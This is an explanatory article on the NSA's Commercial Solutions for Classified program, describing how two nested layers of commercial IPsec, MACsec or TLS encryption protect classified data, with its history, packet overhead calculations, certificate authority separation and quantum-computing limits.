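# Commercial Solutions for Classified: protecting secrets with two layers of commercial encryption

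## Classified networks, Type 1 devices and the commercial alternative

Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for encrypting US government secrets. Under the program, a government office may send classified data across a network it does not trust, such as the public internet, if it encrypts the data twice, using two commercial products from a list that NSA maintains. The older method uses a single encryption device that NSA has certified. The two methods have coexisted since 2012, and NSA policy now makes the commercial one the first option to consider.

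### Why secrets travel on shared cables

Inside a building, a classified network sometimes has its own wires, which the government calls a protected distribution system. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets policy in this field for all federal agencies, gives the rules for these systems in *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015). The rules make it impractical to run such a system across a continent. Where unencrypted secrets pass through a less secure area, the cable needs a protective carrier. One approved type is steel tubing with every joint sealed, mounted an inch from the wall so that an inspector can see around it. The installer should also mark the line at least every three meters. CNSS bars these systems from places where nobody controls access and requires approved encryption there instead. It also prefers encryption for connections between separate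 sites.

The government mostly rents the circuits between its sites. Route Fifty's *New backbone pumps up DISN* (1997) described how the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks, leased circuits from American long-distance carriers, commercial satellite companies and overseas providers. SIPRNet, the military's network for information up to the Secret level, shared some of those links with its unclassified counterpart. The two networks ran in adjacent channels with separate routing tables, and SIPRNet's traffic was also encrypted.

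A packet network cuts data into small addressed pieces and sends them over links that also carry other users' data, so users no longer have their own channels. According to CNSS's *National Policy Governing the Use of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor Products* (2007), packet networks were by then replacing the old government-owned circuits, and national security users had started to rely on commercial and even foreign public networks.

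Encryption makes this tolerable. A device at the edge of each site encrypts data leaving for the other site and decrypts data arriving from it, and the keys stay inside the two sites. Anyone who taps the cable in between collects unreadable data. The receiving device also checks each packet for alterations and discards any that fail. This arrangement is usually called a virtual private network (VPN). The 2015 edition of CNSS's official glossary described a VPN as a protected link "giving the impression of a dedicated line."

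Encryption keeps the contents of traffic secret, as a separate wire would, but it does not provide a separate wire's reliability. An eavesdropper can still see which two sites are communicating, how much and when, and whoever controls the cable can cut it. This trade-off has been worthwhile for most government traffic. According to DISA's description of its *Secret IP* service, customers must supply their own encryption devices.

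### National Security Systems and the devices built for them

How good the encryption must be depends on the kind of system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *national security system* reproduces the statute that defines a National Security System (NSS). An NSS is an information system used or operated by a federal agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf. It must also either handle information the government has classified or serve intelligence, cryptology, command of military forces, weapons, or work critical to a military or intelligence mission. Payroll and similar routine administration do not count as mission-critical work. A private company's system, such as an AI developer's, does not become an NSS merely because it holds something a foreign state would like to steal.

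CNSS requires these systems to use cryptography that NSA has approved. STIG Viewer's *Classified Transmission* (2025) reproduces a matching rule from the Defense Department's inspection checklist, which requires classified information sent electronically to go over an approved secure communications system.

For decades approval usually meant a Type 1 device. CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010) defined a Type 1 product as cryptographic equipment that NSA has classified or certified for encrypting and decrypting classified and sensitive national security information. It is developed under NSA processes, uses NSA-approved algorithms, and protects systems that need "the most stringent protection mechanisms." The 2010 glossary marked the term as a candidate for deletion. The 2015 edition has no entry for it but keeps nearly the same definition under another name, "NSA-approved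 product" (NIST, *NSA approved product*). People in the field, including those at NSA, still use the term Type 1.

Many of these devices are controlled cryptographic items, a term that refers to custody, not the strength of the encryption. According to NIST's *controlled cryptographic item (CCI)*, the equipment is unclassified, but its holders must track it through the government's control system for communications security material, so that someone is accountable for each item and its location is known. This tracking takes money and staff time, and it makes a device awkward to hand out to travelers or install in a lightly guarded office.

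Besides commercial layering, a separate category of NSA-approved products can avoid these controls. NIST's *cryptographic high value product (CHVP)* describes these products as containing only unclassified components and algorithms. They are not controlled items when no key is loaded. CSfC solutions are not CHVPs, though NSA may approve individual components as CHVPs.

The standard Type 1 device on Internet Protocol networks is the High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE). An accompanying specification sets out what different manufacturers' devices must have in common to work together. CNSS's 2007 policy required that, after September 30, 2008, agencies buy only encryptors that met version 3 of the specification. The best-known HAIPE family is the TACLANE, which protects SIPRNet connections.

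HAIPE was always partly public. It wraps packets in the Encapsulating Security Payload, a public internet format that commercial equipment also uses, and version 3 added a mode built on publicly available algorithms. So by 2007, a government encryptor and a good commercial one could already protect a packet in much the same way. The government device differed in NSA's role in developing and certifying it, and in the custody rules.

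### The commercial building blocks

The commercial products in a CSfC solution use public protocols, which are agreed rules for how two machines set up keys and exchange encrypted data. The three protocols that matter here work at different levels of a network, so they hide different information.

IPsec (Internet Protocol Security) encrypts individual network packets. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US program for evaluating commercial security products, describes it in its *Draft Functional Package for IPsec* (2022) as a suite of open standards for private communication over public networks. IPsec connects sites through a method called tunneling. A gateway at the edge of each site negotiates keys with the gateway at the other. The sending gateway then encrypts each outgoing packet whole, including the sender's and recipient's addresses, and puts the result inside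 a new packet addressed to the far gateway. Routers along the way read only the new address. The far gateway checks that nobody has tampered with the contents, decrypts them, and passes the original packet on. The computers at either end need not run IPsec themselves.

TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects a connection between two applications, such as a web browser and a bank's server. It begins with a handshake, in which the programs agree on keys and at least one of them, usually the server, proves its identity. TLS then encrypts the data they exchange. The network addresses of the two machines stay visible because TLS encrypts data inside the packets, not the whole packets. It suits a laptop or phone that needs only one service, where a gateway for a whole site would be excessive.

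MACsec (Media Access Control Security) works lower down, on Ethernet frames, the units in which a wired local network moves data between devices. A MACsec port encrypts each frame as it leaves, and the port at the other end of the link decrypts it. This hides everything inside the frame, including internet addresses, but leaves the Ethernet addresses readable. Network hardware can often do this at the full speed of the link. MACsec's reach is limited because it needs an Ethernet connection between the two devices, which a carrier can supply over a leased line but the ordinary internet does not provide.

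Encryption is of little use if a device has connected to an impostor, so a certificate authority (CA) gives devices a way to verify each other's identity. It issues each device a digital certificate, a short file that ties the device's name to its public key and carries the authority's signature. When two gateways connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, which never leaves the device. The other gateway verifies the signature with a preinstalled copy of the authority's public key, and it should also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate. The authority is a sensitive target because an attacker who controls it can issue a valid certificate to any machine they choose.

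### How the program arose

The first requirement was a set of public algorithms that NSA would accept for protecting secrets. On February 16, 2005, NSA announced Suite B, which consisted of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) for encrypting data and published methods for agreeing on keys, signing messages and detecting changes. A companion set, Suite A, remained secret. Under Suite B, 128-bit AES keys were sufficient for Secret information, while Top Secret required 256-bit keys. Any manufacturer could now build algorithms fit for classified data into an ordinary product. But the product might still use them incorrectly, which is why NSA did not simply approve commercial gateways one at a time.

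NSA instead combined commercial products. It ran three proof-of-concept demonstrations of the Suite B algorithms and their protocols, which included layered commercial products protecting classified information. NSA applied the lessons in its *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (draft version 0.8, March 14, 2012). A capability package gives an approved design and the rules for configuring it, without naming brands. This one called for two IPsec gateways at each site, one behind the other, so that the second layer would still protect the data if a product flaw or an operator's mistake undid the first.

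In the draft, NSA wrote that the new solutions would eliminate the overhead expenses of controlled cryptographic items. The cover carried a warning that using the design outside National Security Systems or appropriate Defense Department systems was at the data owner's risk.

NSA's *Internet Protocol Security (IPsec) Minimum Essential Interoperability Requirements* (2011) had come out only three months earlier, and commercial IPsec products did not yet work together reliably. In the draft, NSA acknowledged that any two approved products would not necessarily connect. Sites had to agree on their equipment and configure both ends of each layer the same way.

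Version 1.0 of NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012) followed on August 17, 2012, with the approval of the director of the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA branch then responsible for protecting government systems. The design had hardly changed from the draft. NSA dropped the remark about overhead expenses from the statement of purpose and renamed its lists of eligible products from "canisters" to "component lists." It also promised to review the package twice a year and required customers to register what they built.

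Accounts that date the program to about 2014 are therefore roughly two years late. NSA's web page for the *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program* has a posting date of March 21, 2012, a week after the draft. According to a February 2013 revision, the program was meant to let agencies field secure communications based on commercial standards "in months, not years." By then NSA had also released a first draft for campus Wi-Fi and was offering a package for mobile devices through a separate program. A government-wide CNSS policy of June 2013 established a preference for layered commercial products, and another, of December 9, 2015, set minimum security measures for every agency that uses CSfC.

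### The program in 2026

NSA started with one package and now lists five in *Capability Packages*, four of them dated March 2026.

| Package | What it covers | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Site Connectivity | Links between two or more networks at the same security level | 1.3.0, March 2026 |
| Mobile Access | Phones, laptops and other devices that reach a classified network from outside | 2.8.0, March 2026 |
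| Campus WLAN | Classified Wi-Fi within controlled spaces | 3.2.0, March 2026 |
| Data at Rest | Stored data on a device that is switched off or that no user has unlocked | 5.1.0, March 2026 |
| Tactical | Portable networks on or near the battlefield | 1.0.0, July 2024 |

Multi-Site Connectivity descends from the 2012 design, which allowed only IPsec. NSA's *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package* (2018) allows IPsec, MACsec or a combination of the two, as does the 2026 version. For mobile access, NSA specifies IPsec as the outer layer and either IPsec or TLS as the inner one, depending on the design.

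Several annexes to the packages cover certificates, keys shared in advance, continuous monitoring, the detection of wireless intruders, and running several packages on common equipment within one organization. In 2015 NSA replaced its Suite B algorithms with the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA), and the 2026 mobile and Wi-Fi packages introduce algorithms from CNSA's second version, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. For now NSA lists these as "objective" requirements, its term for improvements that go beyond the minimum and may become mandatory in a later edition.

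Type 1 devices remain in use. An agency with a new requirement must consider CSfC first, but NSA calls the program an alternative to Type 1 and still supports customers who already own government-designed equipment or whose needs only that equipment can meet. NSA says a CSfC solution may be able to replace a TACLANE, depending on the requirements and on the official who must authorize the system.

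## How data passes through two nested encryption tunnels

A TACLANE is a single box, but a site that follows version 1.3.0 of the Multi-Site Connectivity package has four devices in a row between its classified network and the outside line: an inner encryptor, a gray firewall, an outer encryptor and an outer firewall. The other site has the same four in reverse order. NSA describes the result as "two nested, independent encryption tunnels." The inner tunnel connects the two sites' inner encryptors and runs inside the outer tunnel, which connects their outer encryptors.

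### Red, gray and black

A network's color shows how many layers of encryption protect its data. A red network carries unencrypted classified data, a gray network carries classified data encrypted once, and a black network carries classified data encrypted twice.

The two encryptors separate the red, gray and black networks. The red network ends at the inner encryptor's inward-facing port. The gray network lies between the inner and outer encryptors and includes the gray firewall and the equipment for managing the gray devices. Everything beyond the outer encryptor's outward-facing port is black, including the short cable to the outer firewall. The system's owner, or a third party the owner trusts, must control the red and gray networks. Anyone may run the black network, which is often the public internet.

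People who work with Type 1 devices use only two labels for data, red and black, because one certified device makes readable data safe to send over an untrusted line in a single step. Layering creates a state in between, in which one commercial product has encrypted the data but NSA does not yet accept the data as safe to release.

### From site A to site B

Suppose a computer on a Secret network at site A sends part of a report to a server on the matching network at site B, and both layers use IPsec. Before any data moves, the outer encryptors agree on keys across the black network. The inner encryptors then negotiate their own keys through the outer tunnel, so an eavesdropper on the internet cannot read even their opening messages. Each tunnel has a separate key for each direction, so a two-way exchange uses four data keys.

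The packet starts out addressed from the computer to the server, and someone tapping the red network can read all of it. Red routers deliver it to the inner encryptor, which discards any packet whose addresses do not match its list of traffic allowed through the tunnel. The encryptor encrypts the whole packet, including the addresses, using AES in Galois/Counter Mode (AES-GCM), which also computes a 16-byte tag that the receiver uses to detect changes. The encryptor adds a sequence number and a new header addressed from its own gray address to the inner encryptor at site B.

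On the gray network, an observer can read the addresses of the two inner encryptors, the sequence number, the tunnel identifier, and the packet's length and time of passage, but cannot tell which computers are communicating or what they are sending. The gray firewall can read only this same information, so it cannot search the contents for malware or leaked documents. It checks that each packet is IPsec traffic between two inner encryptors that are permitted to communicate, and drops everything else. It also keeps user traffic away from the gray management equipment.

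The outer encryptor treats the gray packet as ordinary data. It encrypts the entire packet under its own key and adds a third header, addressed to the outer encryptor at site B. The outer firewall then lets out only IPsec traffic and key negotiation between known outer encryptors. If a misconfigured outer encryptor leaks gray traffic without the second layer of encryption, the firewall may stop it because its addresses won't match those of known outer encryptors.

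On the black network, an observer can read the addresses of the two outer encryptors and measure the size, timing and volume of the traffic. The outer encryption hides the gray addresses, so the observer cannot count the inner encryptors behind each outer one. But the observer can still tell a nightly backup from a telephone call by its traffic pattern. IPsec has optional padding and dummy packets that disguise such patterns, but they use extra bandwidth. Many IPsec gateways also copy a packet's priority marking into the new header so that carriers can prioritize voice traffic. If both layers do this, a marking made on the red network reaches the internet unencrypted.

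At site B, the outer firewall discards packets from unexpected addresses. The outer encryptor recomputes each packet's tag and rejects the packet if it has been altered. It also rejects any packet whose sequence number it has already accepted, which prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded packet. It then removes the outer layer of encryption and sends the gray packet through the gray firewall to the inner encryptor, which makes the same checks with a different key. After decrypting the packet, the inner encryptor also checks that its red addresses belong in this tunnel. The server then receives the original packet, and its reply crosses the same eight devices in the opposite direction.

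In symbols, let R be the red packet, K₁ and K₂ the inner and outer keys, and H₁ and H₂ the gray and black headers. If E stands for encryption and ‖ for joining two pieces end to end, then:

Gray packet: G = H₁ ‖ E(K₁, R)

Black packet: B = H₂ ‖ E(K₂, G) = H₂ ‖ E(K₂, H₁ ‖ E(K₁, R))

R sits inside two encryptions in the black packet, but H₁ sits inside only one.

### Why the gray network needs a guard

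That asymmetry explains two rules that otherwise look strange. The number of layers over each part of the packet depends on where the packet is:

| Part of the packet | Red network | Gray network | Black network |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's data and red addresses | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gray addresses | not yet added | 0 | 1 |
| Black addresses | not yet added | not yet added | 0 |

The owner must physically guard gray equipment as if it were classified, and gray cables as if they were red, although all the user data on them is encrypted. The case for two layers assumes that either one may fail, and an intruder who plugs into the gray network has only the inner layer left to defeat. An intruder could also tamper with the outer encryptor from its trusted side. So an agency cannot put its inner encryptor in a secure room and its outer encryptor in an ordinary telecommunications closet down the hall,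 with an unprotected cable between them.

The other rule bars an organization from using the package if its classification authority decides that the gray addresses are classified. That could happen if the addresses showed which site hosted a secret program. The program's files would still cross the internet under two layers of encryption, but the addresses would cross under only one and would be unencrypted inside the building. Extra guards around the gray room would protect the addresses only inside the building. The organization would have to choose gray addresses that reveal nothing classified, or find another solution.

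A network is therefore gray only if the user data on it is encrypted once and everything still readable there is unclassified.

### IPsec or MACsec in each layer

The example used IPsec twice, but either layer can use MACsec instead, which gives four combinations. Both ends of a layer must use the same protocol.

| Inner layer | Outer layer | Connection it needs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | IPsec | Any internet-protocol network, including the public internet | Carries only internet-protocol packets, and each one grows by about 110 bytes |
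| IPsec | MACsec | An Ethernet path between the outer devices, such as fiber or a leased Ethernet circuit | Cannot cross the ordinary internet, and Ethernet addresses stay readable on the black network |
| MACsec | IPsec | Any internet-protocol network | Something must repackage Ethernet frames as internet packets before the outer layer, and the gray firewall cannot filter the frames by internet address |
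| MACsec | MACsec | An Ethernet path all the way between the inner devices | Every switch on the way must forward the encrypted frames untouched |

The outer layer is usually IPsec for offices that connect over the internet and MACsec, for its speed, between buildings with their own fiber.

The choice of inner layer depends more on how the sites want to connect their networks. IPsec connects separate networks, and each site runs its own. With MACsec inside, the two sites can behave like one local network and can pass traffic that does not use internet addresses. If the outer layer is IPsec, a device must first wrap each MACsec frame in a packet, because an IPsec tunnel accepts only packets. This adds another set of headers.

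Double MACsec is the simplest combination on paper but can be difficult to run in practice. MACsec devices set up their keys by sending messages to a reserved group address, and ordinary Ethernet switches do not forward those messages. A carrier's switches may drop them unless the carrier has set up the circuit to let them through or the operator can change the address. The outer devices must also forward the inner devices' key messages. Because MACsec leaves a frame's Ethernet addresses in place, two layers may hide them no better than one. If the outer devices simply switch the frames, the addresses readable on the gray network are still readable on the black one.

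### Several classification levels behind one outer encryptor

The two networks that a tunnel joins must be at the same security level. NSA defines that level by classification, such as Secret or Top Secret, along with compartments, which restrict information to people cleared for a particular subject, and controls on further distribution. A Secret network open to an allied government is therefore at a different level from one closed to foreigners.

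If an agency handles data at several security levels, each level needs its own red network and inner encryptor, but the inner encryptors can all connect to one gray network with one outer encryptor and one line to the outside. A site with three levels then needs four encryptors instead of six.

The gray firewall and the inner encryption keys keep the levels apart on the shared stretch. The firewall allows the Secret inner encryptor at site A to reach only its Secret counterpart at site B, and likewise for Top Secret. If the firewall fails and a Top Secret packet arrives at the Secret encryptor, that encryptor does not hold the right key, so the tag check fails and the encryptor drops the packet. A routing mistake on the gray network therefore causes some traffic to be lost but does not disclose anything.

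The outer encryptor does not help separate the classification levels. On the gray network, Secret and Top Secret packets travel together, each protected by a single layer of encryption. Inside the building, the inner encryptors, the firewall's rules and the locked room protect one level from another. The room has to meet the standard for the highest level present. If the outer encryptor stops, all levels lose their connection.

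NSA has been more cautious about sharing over Wi-Fi, where the radio equipment provides the outer layer. In the March 2026 edition of the Campus WLAN package, NSA clarified that it prefers separate wireless access systems when an installation handles more than one classification. NSA is more permissive about sharing between kinds of connection. The Enterprise Gray annex lets an organization run site links, classified Wi-Fi and mobile access together to reduce costs, and manage the gray equipment at its sites from a central location.

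### What two tunnels add to each packet

Each IPsec tunnel makes a packet longer. With AES-GCM over version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), the encryptor adds:

- a new address header of 20 bytes
- an Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) header of 8 bytes, which holds the tunnel identifier and sequence number
- an initialization vector of 8 bytes, a value that must never repeat under the same key
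- a trailer of 2 bytes, after enough padding to make the encrypted part a multiple of 4 bytes
- an authentication tag of 16 bytes

The fixed parts other than the trailer come to 52 bytes. A packet of P bytes therefore leaves the encryptor with a length of

L(P) = 52 + (P + 2, rounded up to a multiple of 4).

Most Ethernet links carry packets of at most 1,500 bytes, so the largest usable red packet is the largest P for which L(L(P)) does not exceed 1,500. The outer encryptor adds 52 bytes, which leaves 1,448 for the gray packet, its 2-byte trailer and any padding, so the gray packet can be at most 1,446 bytes. The inner encryptor also adds 52 bytes, which leaves 1,394 for the encrypted part. The length of that part must be a multiple of 4, so it can be at most 1,392 bytes, including a 2-byte trailer, and the red packet can be at most 1,390. A red packet of that size becomes 1,444 bytes on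 the gray network and, with two bytes of padding, 1,500 on the black network. A 1,391-byte red packet would become 1,504 bytes on the black network, which exceeds the limit.

| Red packet | On the gray network | On the black network | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes (a bare acknowledgment) | 96 | 152 | 280% |
| 200 bytes (a typical voice packet) | 256 | 312 | 56% |
| 1,390 bytes | 1,444 | 1,500 | 8% |
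| 1,500 bytes | 1,556 | 1,612 | 7% |

A full link moves about 7.5 percent less data during large file transfers. The usual internet and transport headers take 40 of the 1,390 bytes in each packet, leaving 1,350 for the file, compared with 1,460 on the same link without encryption. The loss is far greater for voice traffic and short sensor readings. The 1,390-byte limit also depends on the network. Version 6 of the Internet Protocol has 40-byte headers, and using it in both layers lowers the limit to 1,350 bytes. If the outer tunnel has to pass through equipment that rewrites addresses, as most home and hotel routers do, IPsec adds another 8-byte header and the IPv4 limit becomes 1,382. On some high-speed networks, links accept 9,000-byte packets, so a red packet can be 8,890 bytes and the overhead falls to about one percent.

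Computers on the red network do not account for the bytes that the two layers of encryption add, and by default they send packets of up to 1,500 bytes. An encryptor can split an oversized packet, but this slows the encryptor down and doubles the number of packets to process. It can also reject the packet and return an error message so that the sender uses smaller ones. Firewalls often block those messages, in which case a connection opens normally, because its first packets are small, but hangs when someone transfers a file. Administrators usually avoid these problems by limiting packets on the red side to 1,390 bytes or slightly less.

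Each MACsec layer adds 24 or 32 bytes to the frame, outside the packet. If the link accepts slightly longer frames, two MACsec layers can carry a full 1,500-byte red packet without splitting it, while IPsec inside MACsec can carry a red packet of at most 1,446 bytes.

### Phones and laptops

In a multi-site installation, the users' computers do none of the encryption. In NSA's *Mobile Access Capability Package* (2018), the phone or laptop is one end of both tunnels. The outer tunnel uses IPsec, and the inner tunnel uses either IPsec or TLS. The other end of the inner tunnel is a VPN gateway or a TLS-protected server.

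In the TLS version, an application on the phone opens a TLS connection to a server at the edge of the red network and encrypts its data for that server. The phone's operating system puts the result into ordinary packets. An IPsec client on the phone encrypts those packets and sends them over a cellular or Wi-Fi connection to the organization's outer gateway. The gateway removes the IPsec layer, the gray firewall checks the packets, and the server removes the TLS layer.

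An inner IPsec client can encrypt everything the device sends, whereas inner TLS protects only the connections of applications that use it. An application that failed to use TLS would have only the outer layer protecting its data. According to Peraton Labs' product page *SecureIO for CSfC*, NIAP must test and approve every application that implements TLS. Someone on the gray network can see a device and a gateway if the inner layer is IPsec. If it is TLS, they can also see which server the user has contacted, the port number (which often reveals the type of service), and the unencrypted start of the TLS handshake.

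TLS adds less overhead. Its current version, 1.3, adds 22 bytes to each record, and a record can hold up to 16,384 bytes, enough to fill about a dozen packets.

The phone holds the data in red, gray and black form, separated by software where a site would use cables and locked rooms. NSA has changed its position on adding a physical boundary. Version 1.0 of the mobile package, from April 2015, removed an option to run the outer layer on a separate computer. More recently, NSA has published a draft addendum on devices whose layers run on separate hardware, including requirements for a dedicated outer device, and its monitoring annex now covers dedicated outer VPNs. With separate hardware, the user carries two devices, but the one connected to the internet never holds red data.

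### Stored data

The same device encrypts stored data and later decrypts it, and the threat is a thief who takes the device in between. The Data at Rest package therefore uses two encryption products on one machine, commonly a file encryptor and a full-disk encryptor. When the user saves a document, the file encryptor encrypts it first. The operating system then passes the result to the disk encryptor, which encrypts every block it writes, including the directory that lists the files. To read the document, the user first unlocks the disk, normally before the operating system starts, and then unlocks the file.

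A thief who defeated only the disk layer would find encrypted files and could probably read their sizes and dates, and perhaps their names, which is similar to what an observer on a gray network sees. Two layers of full-disk encryption would hide those details as well. In version 5.1.0 of the package, NSA added a design that does this entirely in software. It also expanded the use of multi-factor authentication and an optional feature that restricts access based on the device's location.

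Disk encryption also uses different mathematics from the tunnels. A disk block has a fixed size, leaving no room for headers or tags, so disk encryptors generally use a form of AES whose output is exactly as long as its input, and two layers take up no extra space. Without a tag, though, the disk encryptor cannot reliably detect changes. If someone alters a stored block, it decrypts to nonsense and the software may not raise an alarm, whereas an IPsec gateway would discard an altered packet.

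### When a device or a line fails

The design puts secrecy ahead of availability, so data moves only when both layers work. If the outer encryptor at site A fails, the connection stops, because the inner encryptor has no approved way to send its traffic under a single layer. An expired certificate in either layer also stops the connection.

A link with more devices in series also fails more often. Suppose that every device works 99.9 percent of the time and that failures are independent. A link with a single encryptor at each end would be down for about 17 hours a year. A multi-site link with eight devices would work 0.999⁸, or 99.2 percent, of the time, and be down for about 70 hours a year. If each device had an equally reliable backup that took over instantly, the downtime would fall to about four minutes. Real systems do worse, partly because a device and its backup normally run the same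 software, so one bad update can stop both.

NSA leaves much of this to options outside the basic package. The Enterprise Gray annex includes measures for maintaining access to classified resources when a site fails. The annex on symmetric keys, which two devices share in advance, includes guidance on using these keys in high-availability systems.

Standby encryptors need care because AES-GCM must never use the same initialization vector twice with one key. If a standby device takes over with a copy of the key and reuses values that the failed device has already sent, an eavesdropper can combine the two sets of packets to learn about their contents, and may be able to forge authentication tags. The standby can take over safely by negotiating fresh keys, which interrupts traffic for a few seconds. If only an outer encryptor has failed, the inner tunnel can often survive the interruption, and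 the users' computers resend any lost data.

Duplicate equipment does not protect the black network, where an attacker can still cut the line or fill it with junk traffic. The outer firewall discards the junk, but only after that traffic has used up the link's capacity. An organization that cannot tolerate such an outage has to buy a second circuit, preferably from a different carrier and along a different route.

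## How the two layers are kept separate

NSA calls the two tunnels independent, meaning that its rules forbid them to depend on the same product, machine, operating system, certificate authority or management network. They do use the same approved algorithms, which a large quantum computer could exploit.

In the March 2012 draft, NSA considered one layer of Suite B encryption strong enough on its own. The second layer was a precaution against flaws and mistakes, including any weakness an adversary had planted. NSA wrote the separation rules so that a new weakness would usually affect only one layer.

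### Makers, hardware and software

The draft required the inner and outer encryptors to come from different vendors, neither a subsidiary of the other, and to run on separate physical hardware. The two devices also had to use different operating systems for their critical security functions, and two versions of one vendor's system counted as the same system.

NSA was less strict about cryptographic libraries, the ready-made code that does the encrypting. Manufacturers often take this code from a shared source, such as the open-source OpenSSL project, so two different brands can contain the same code. NSA advised buyers to choose devices with different libraries, but only if they could find out which libraries the devices used. The draft's testing chapter also required inspectors to confirm that the outer encryptor was a dedicated hardware device. The chapter on choosing products has no such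 rule, so the requirement may be left over from an earlier version.

By the 2018 edition of the Multi-Site Connectivity package, NSA had relaxed the vendor rule. Both encryptors could come from one manufacturer if they were different products and NSA had judged them independent enough. To qualify, the manufacturer has to document what the two products share, including cryptographic hardware, operating systems, libraries and development teams. A buyer in 2012 might not have been able to get the information about libraries.

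| What must differ | March 2012 draft | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Always | Yes, unless NSA has found two products from one manufacturer independent |
| Physical hardware | Always | Always |
| Operating system | Always, and a different version is not enough | Same rule |
| Cryptographic library | Advised, where the buyer can find out | NSA reviews it when both products come from one manufacturer |

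The 2018 edition also required a supply chain threat assessment of each listed product before purchase. The current rules are in section 9 of version 1.3.0. A buyer has to check the pair of devices against them, because two products on the Components List may each be eligible for a layer but not be a valid pair.

Requiring different manufacturers for the two layers does not fully separate their suppliers, because competing companies may buy the same network chip or hire the same contract factory. In the draft, NSA acknowledged that vendors subcontract parts of their products and that it is often hard to tell where the pieces were made. As one precaution, it forbade buyers from mentioning in purchasing documents that the equipment would protect classified information, which would make it harder for a supplier to identify government units and tamper with them.

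### Two certificate authorities

If one certificate authority (CA) served both layers, an attacker who took control of it could impersonate two connected sites to each other, even if all four genuine encryptors were working perfectly. The attacker would issue certificates for a false outer encryptor and a false inner one, then put both on the path between the sites.

NSA required a different certificate authority (CA) for each layer and required each encryptor to trust only the CAs of its own layer, so that an attacker who controls the outer CA can reach only the gray network. The inner encryptors do not hold the outer CA's public key, so they reject any certificate it has signed.

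The two CAs also sit on different networks. In the 2012 design, the outer CA is on the gray management network and the inner CA is on the red network. An organization can often use the CA that already serves its classified network for the inner layer, without further approval. It usually has to build the outer one, because the gray management network is small and local. NSA set these conditions for the outer CA:

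- The organization must choose the product from NSA's list and get its authorizing official to approve the CA's use.
- The CA may issue certificates only to outer encryptors or for its own operations, and only for a limited set of names.
- Each encryptor's key may be valid for at most 14 months. The encryptor may use it only to prove its identity, and nobody may keep a spare copy.

Staff install the first certificates by hand, in a room secured for the highest classification the network carries. Renewals are sent over the network itself, but if a certificate expires before it is renewed, staff must repeat the manual process. The draft also barred encryptors from using the certificates that manufacturers often install at the factory, which would have let a third party vouch for devices.

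Revocation was a weaker point. NSA required administrators to update each encryptor's list of revoked certificates whenever they renewed its key and whenever the authorizing official ordered an update after a possible compromise. If nobody noticed a compromise, an outer encryptor could go up to 14 months without a new list.

The number of CAs depends on who runs the sites. If one site manages all the others, two CAs are enough. If the sites are independent, each may run its own pair, and every encryptor must then trust all the CAs in its layer. With ten such sites, an attacker who compromises any one of the ten outer CAs can issue a certificate for a false outer encryptor. The attacker would still need to compromise one of the ten inner CAs to get through the second layer.

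NSA has since moved the rules on certificates and keys into a separate Key Management Requirements Annex, now at version 3.0.0, which an organization must follow along with its package. The annex still requires separate inner and outer CAs. A layer that uses only keys shared in advance, as MACsec links commonly do, needs no CA because it has no certificates.

### Administrators, workstations and logs

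An administrator's workstation can change an encryptor's settings, so malware on a workstation that managed both layers could switch off both. The 2012 draft put the inner encryptor's workstation on the red network and the outer encryptor's on the gray management network, which had no direct connection to the red or black networks. NSA required staff to use these workstations only for managing the encryptors. Each layer also gets its clock and name services from its own side. An encryptor uses the clock to decide whether a certificate has expired.

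The rules for people were looser at first. The draft required three different people to serve as security administrator (who ran the equipment), CA administrator and auditor. It also required different CA administrators for red and gray. But it made the security administrator responsible for all the products at a site, so one person could configure both encryptors. In later packages, NSA required different people to administer the red and gray equipment, so a small office needs more cleared staff.

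The auditor still works across both layers. Under the 2012 rules, the auditor could read the records on both the inner and outer administration machines, and had to review them at least every quarter and keep them for a year. The records cover failed logins, changes to settings, certificate operations and unexpected traffic. By comparing the two sets, an auditor may notice that the inner encryptor has been receiving packets that the outer one should have blocked, which is an early sign that the outer encryptor has failed or that someone has broken into it. With quarterly reviews, however, that sign could go unnoticed for three months, and NSA now has a separate annex on continuous monitoring.

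NSA also required any intrusion detection system on the gray data network to work only on that network, with no link to its counterparts on the red or black networks. Such a link could let data bypass the encryptors.

When a central site manages a distant outer encryptor, its commands cross the black network inside only the outer tunnel, because the inner tunnel does not reach the gray management network. NSA required a second form of encryption for these commands, such as TLS or SSH, a common protocol for remote administration. It let some data that the outer encryptor produces itself, including logs, cross under one layer, which it considered acceptable given the data's intelligence value.

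### The algorithms both layers share

The rules that separated the layers by maker, key and staff did not require them to use different mathematics. The 2012 draft required both layers to use elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman for key agreement and both CAs to sign certificates with a related elliptic-curve method. CNSA 1.0, the successor to Suite B, also allowed two older families, RSA and ordinary Diffie–Hellman. A large quantum computer could break all of these methods, so an organization that used RSA certificates in one layer and elliptic curves in the other would gain no protection against such a machine.

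In elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, two encryptors start from a public point P on a curve. One picks a secret number a and sends aP, and the other picks a secret number b and sends bP. Both can now calculate abP, from which they derive their keys. An eavesdropper sees aP and bP, but on the curve approved for Top Secret, finding a from aP would take an ordinary computer about 2¹⁹² steps. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would find the secret number a far more quickly, and the eavesdropper could then calculate a(bP) = abP.

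This matters even if no quantum computer is large enough yet, because an adversary can record black traffic now, including the opening messages of the outer tunnel. A large enough quantum computer would later recover the outer keys from those messages. Removing the outer encryption would then expose the inner tunnel's opening messages, and the same calculation would recover the inner keys.

The second layer therefore only doubles the work, which may be small under the 2012 settings. The encryptors ran a full key negotiation every 24 hours and replaced their data keys every 8 hours, but NSA specified no "perfect forward secrecy," so the replacement keys came from the same day's negotiation. One quantum calculation would open a day of traffic in one layer. Opening both layers of a year of recordings from one pair of sites would take about 730 calculations, and a machine that could do the first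 could presumably do the rest.

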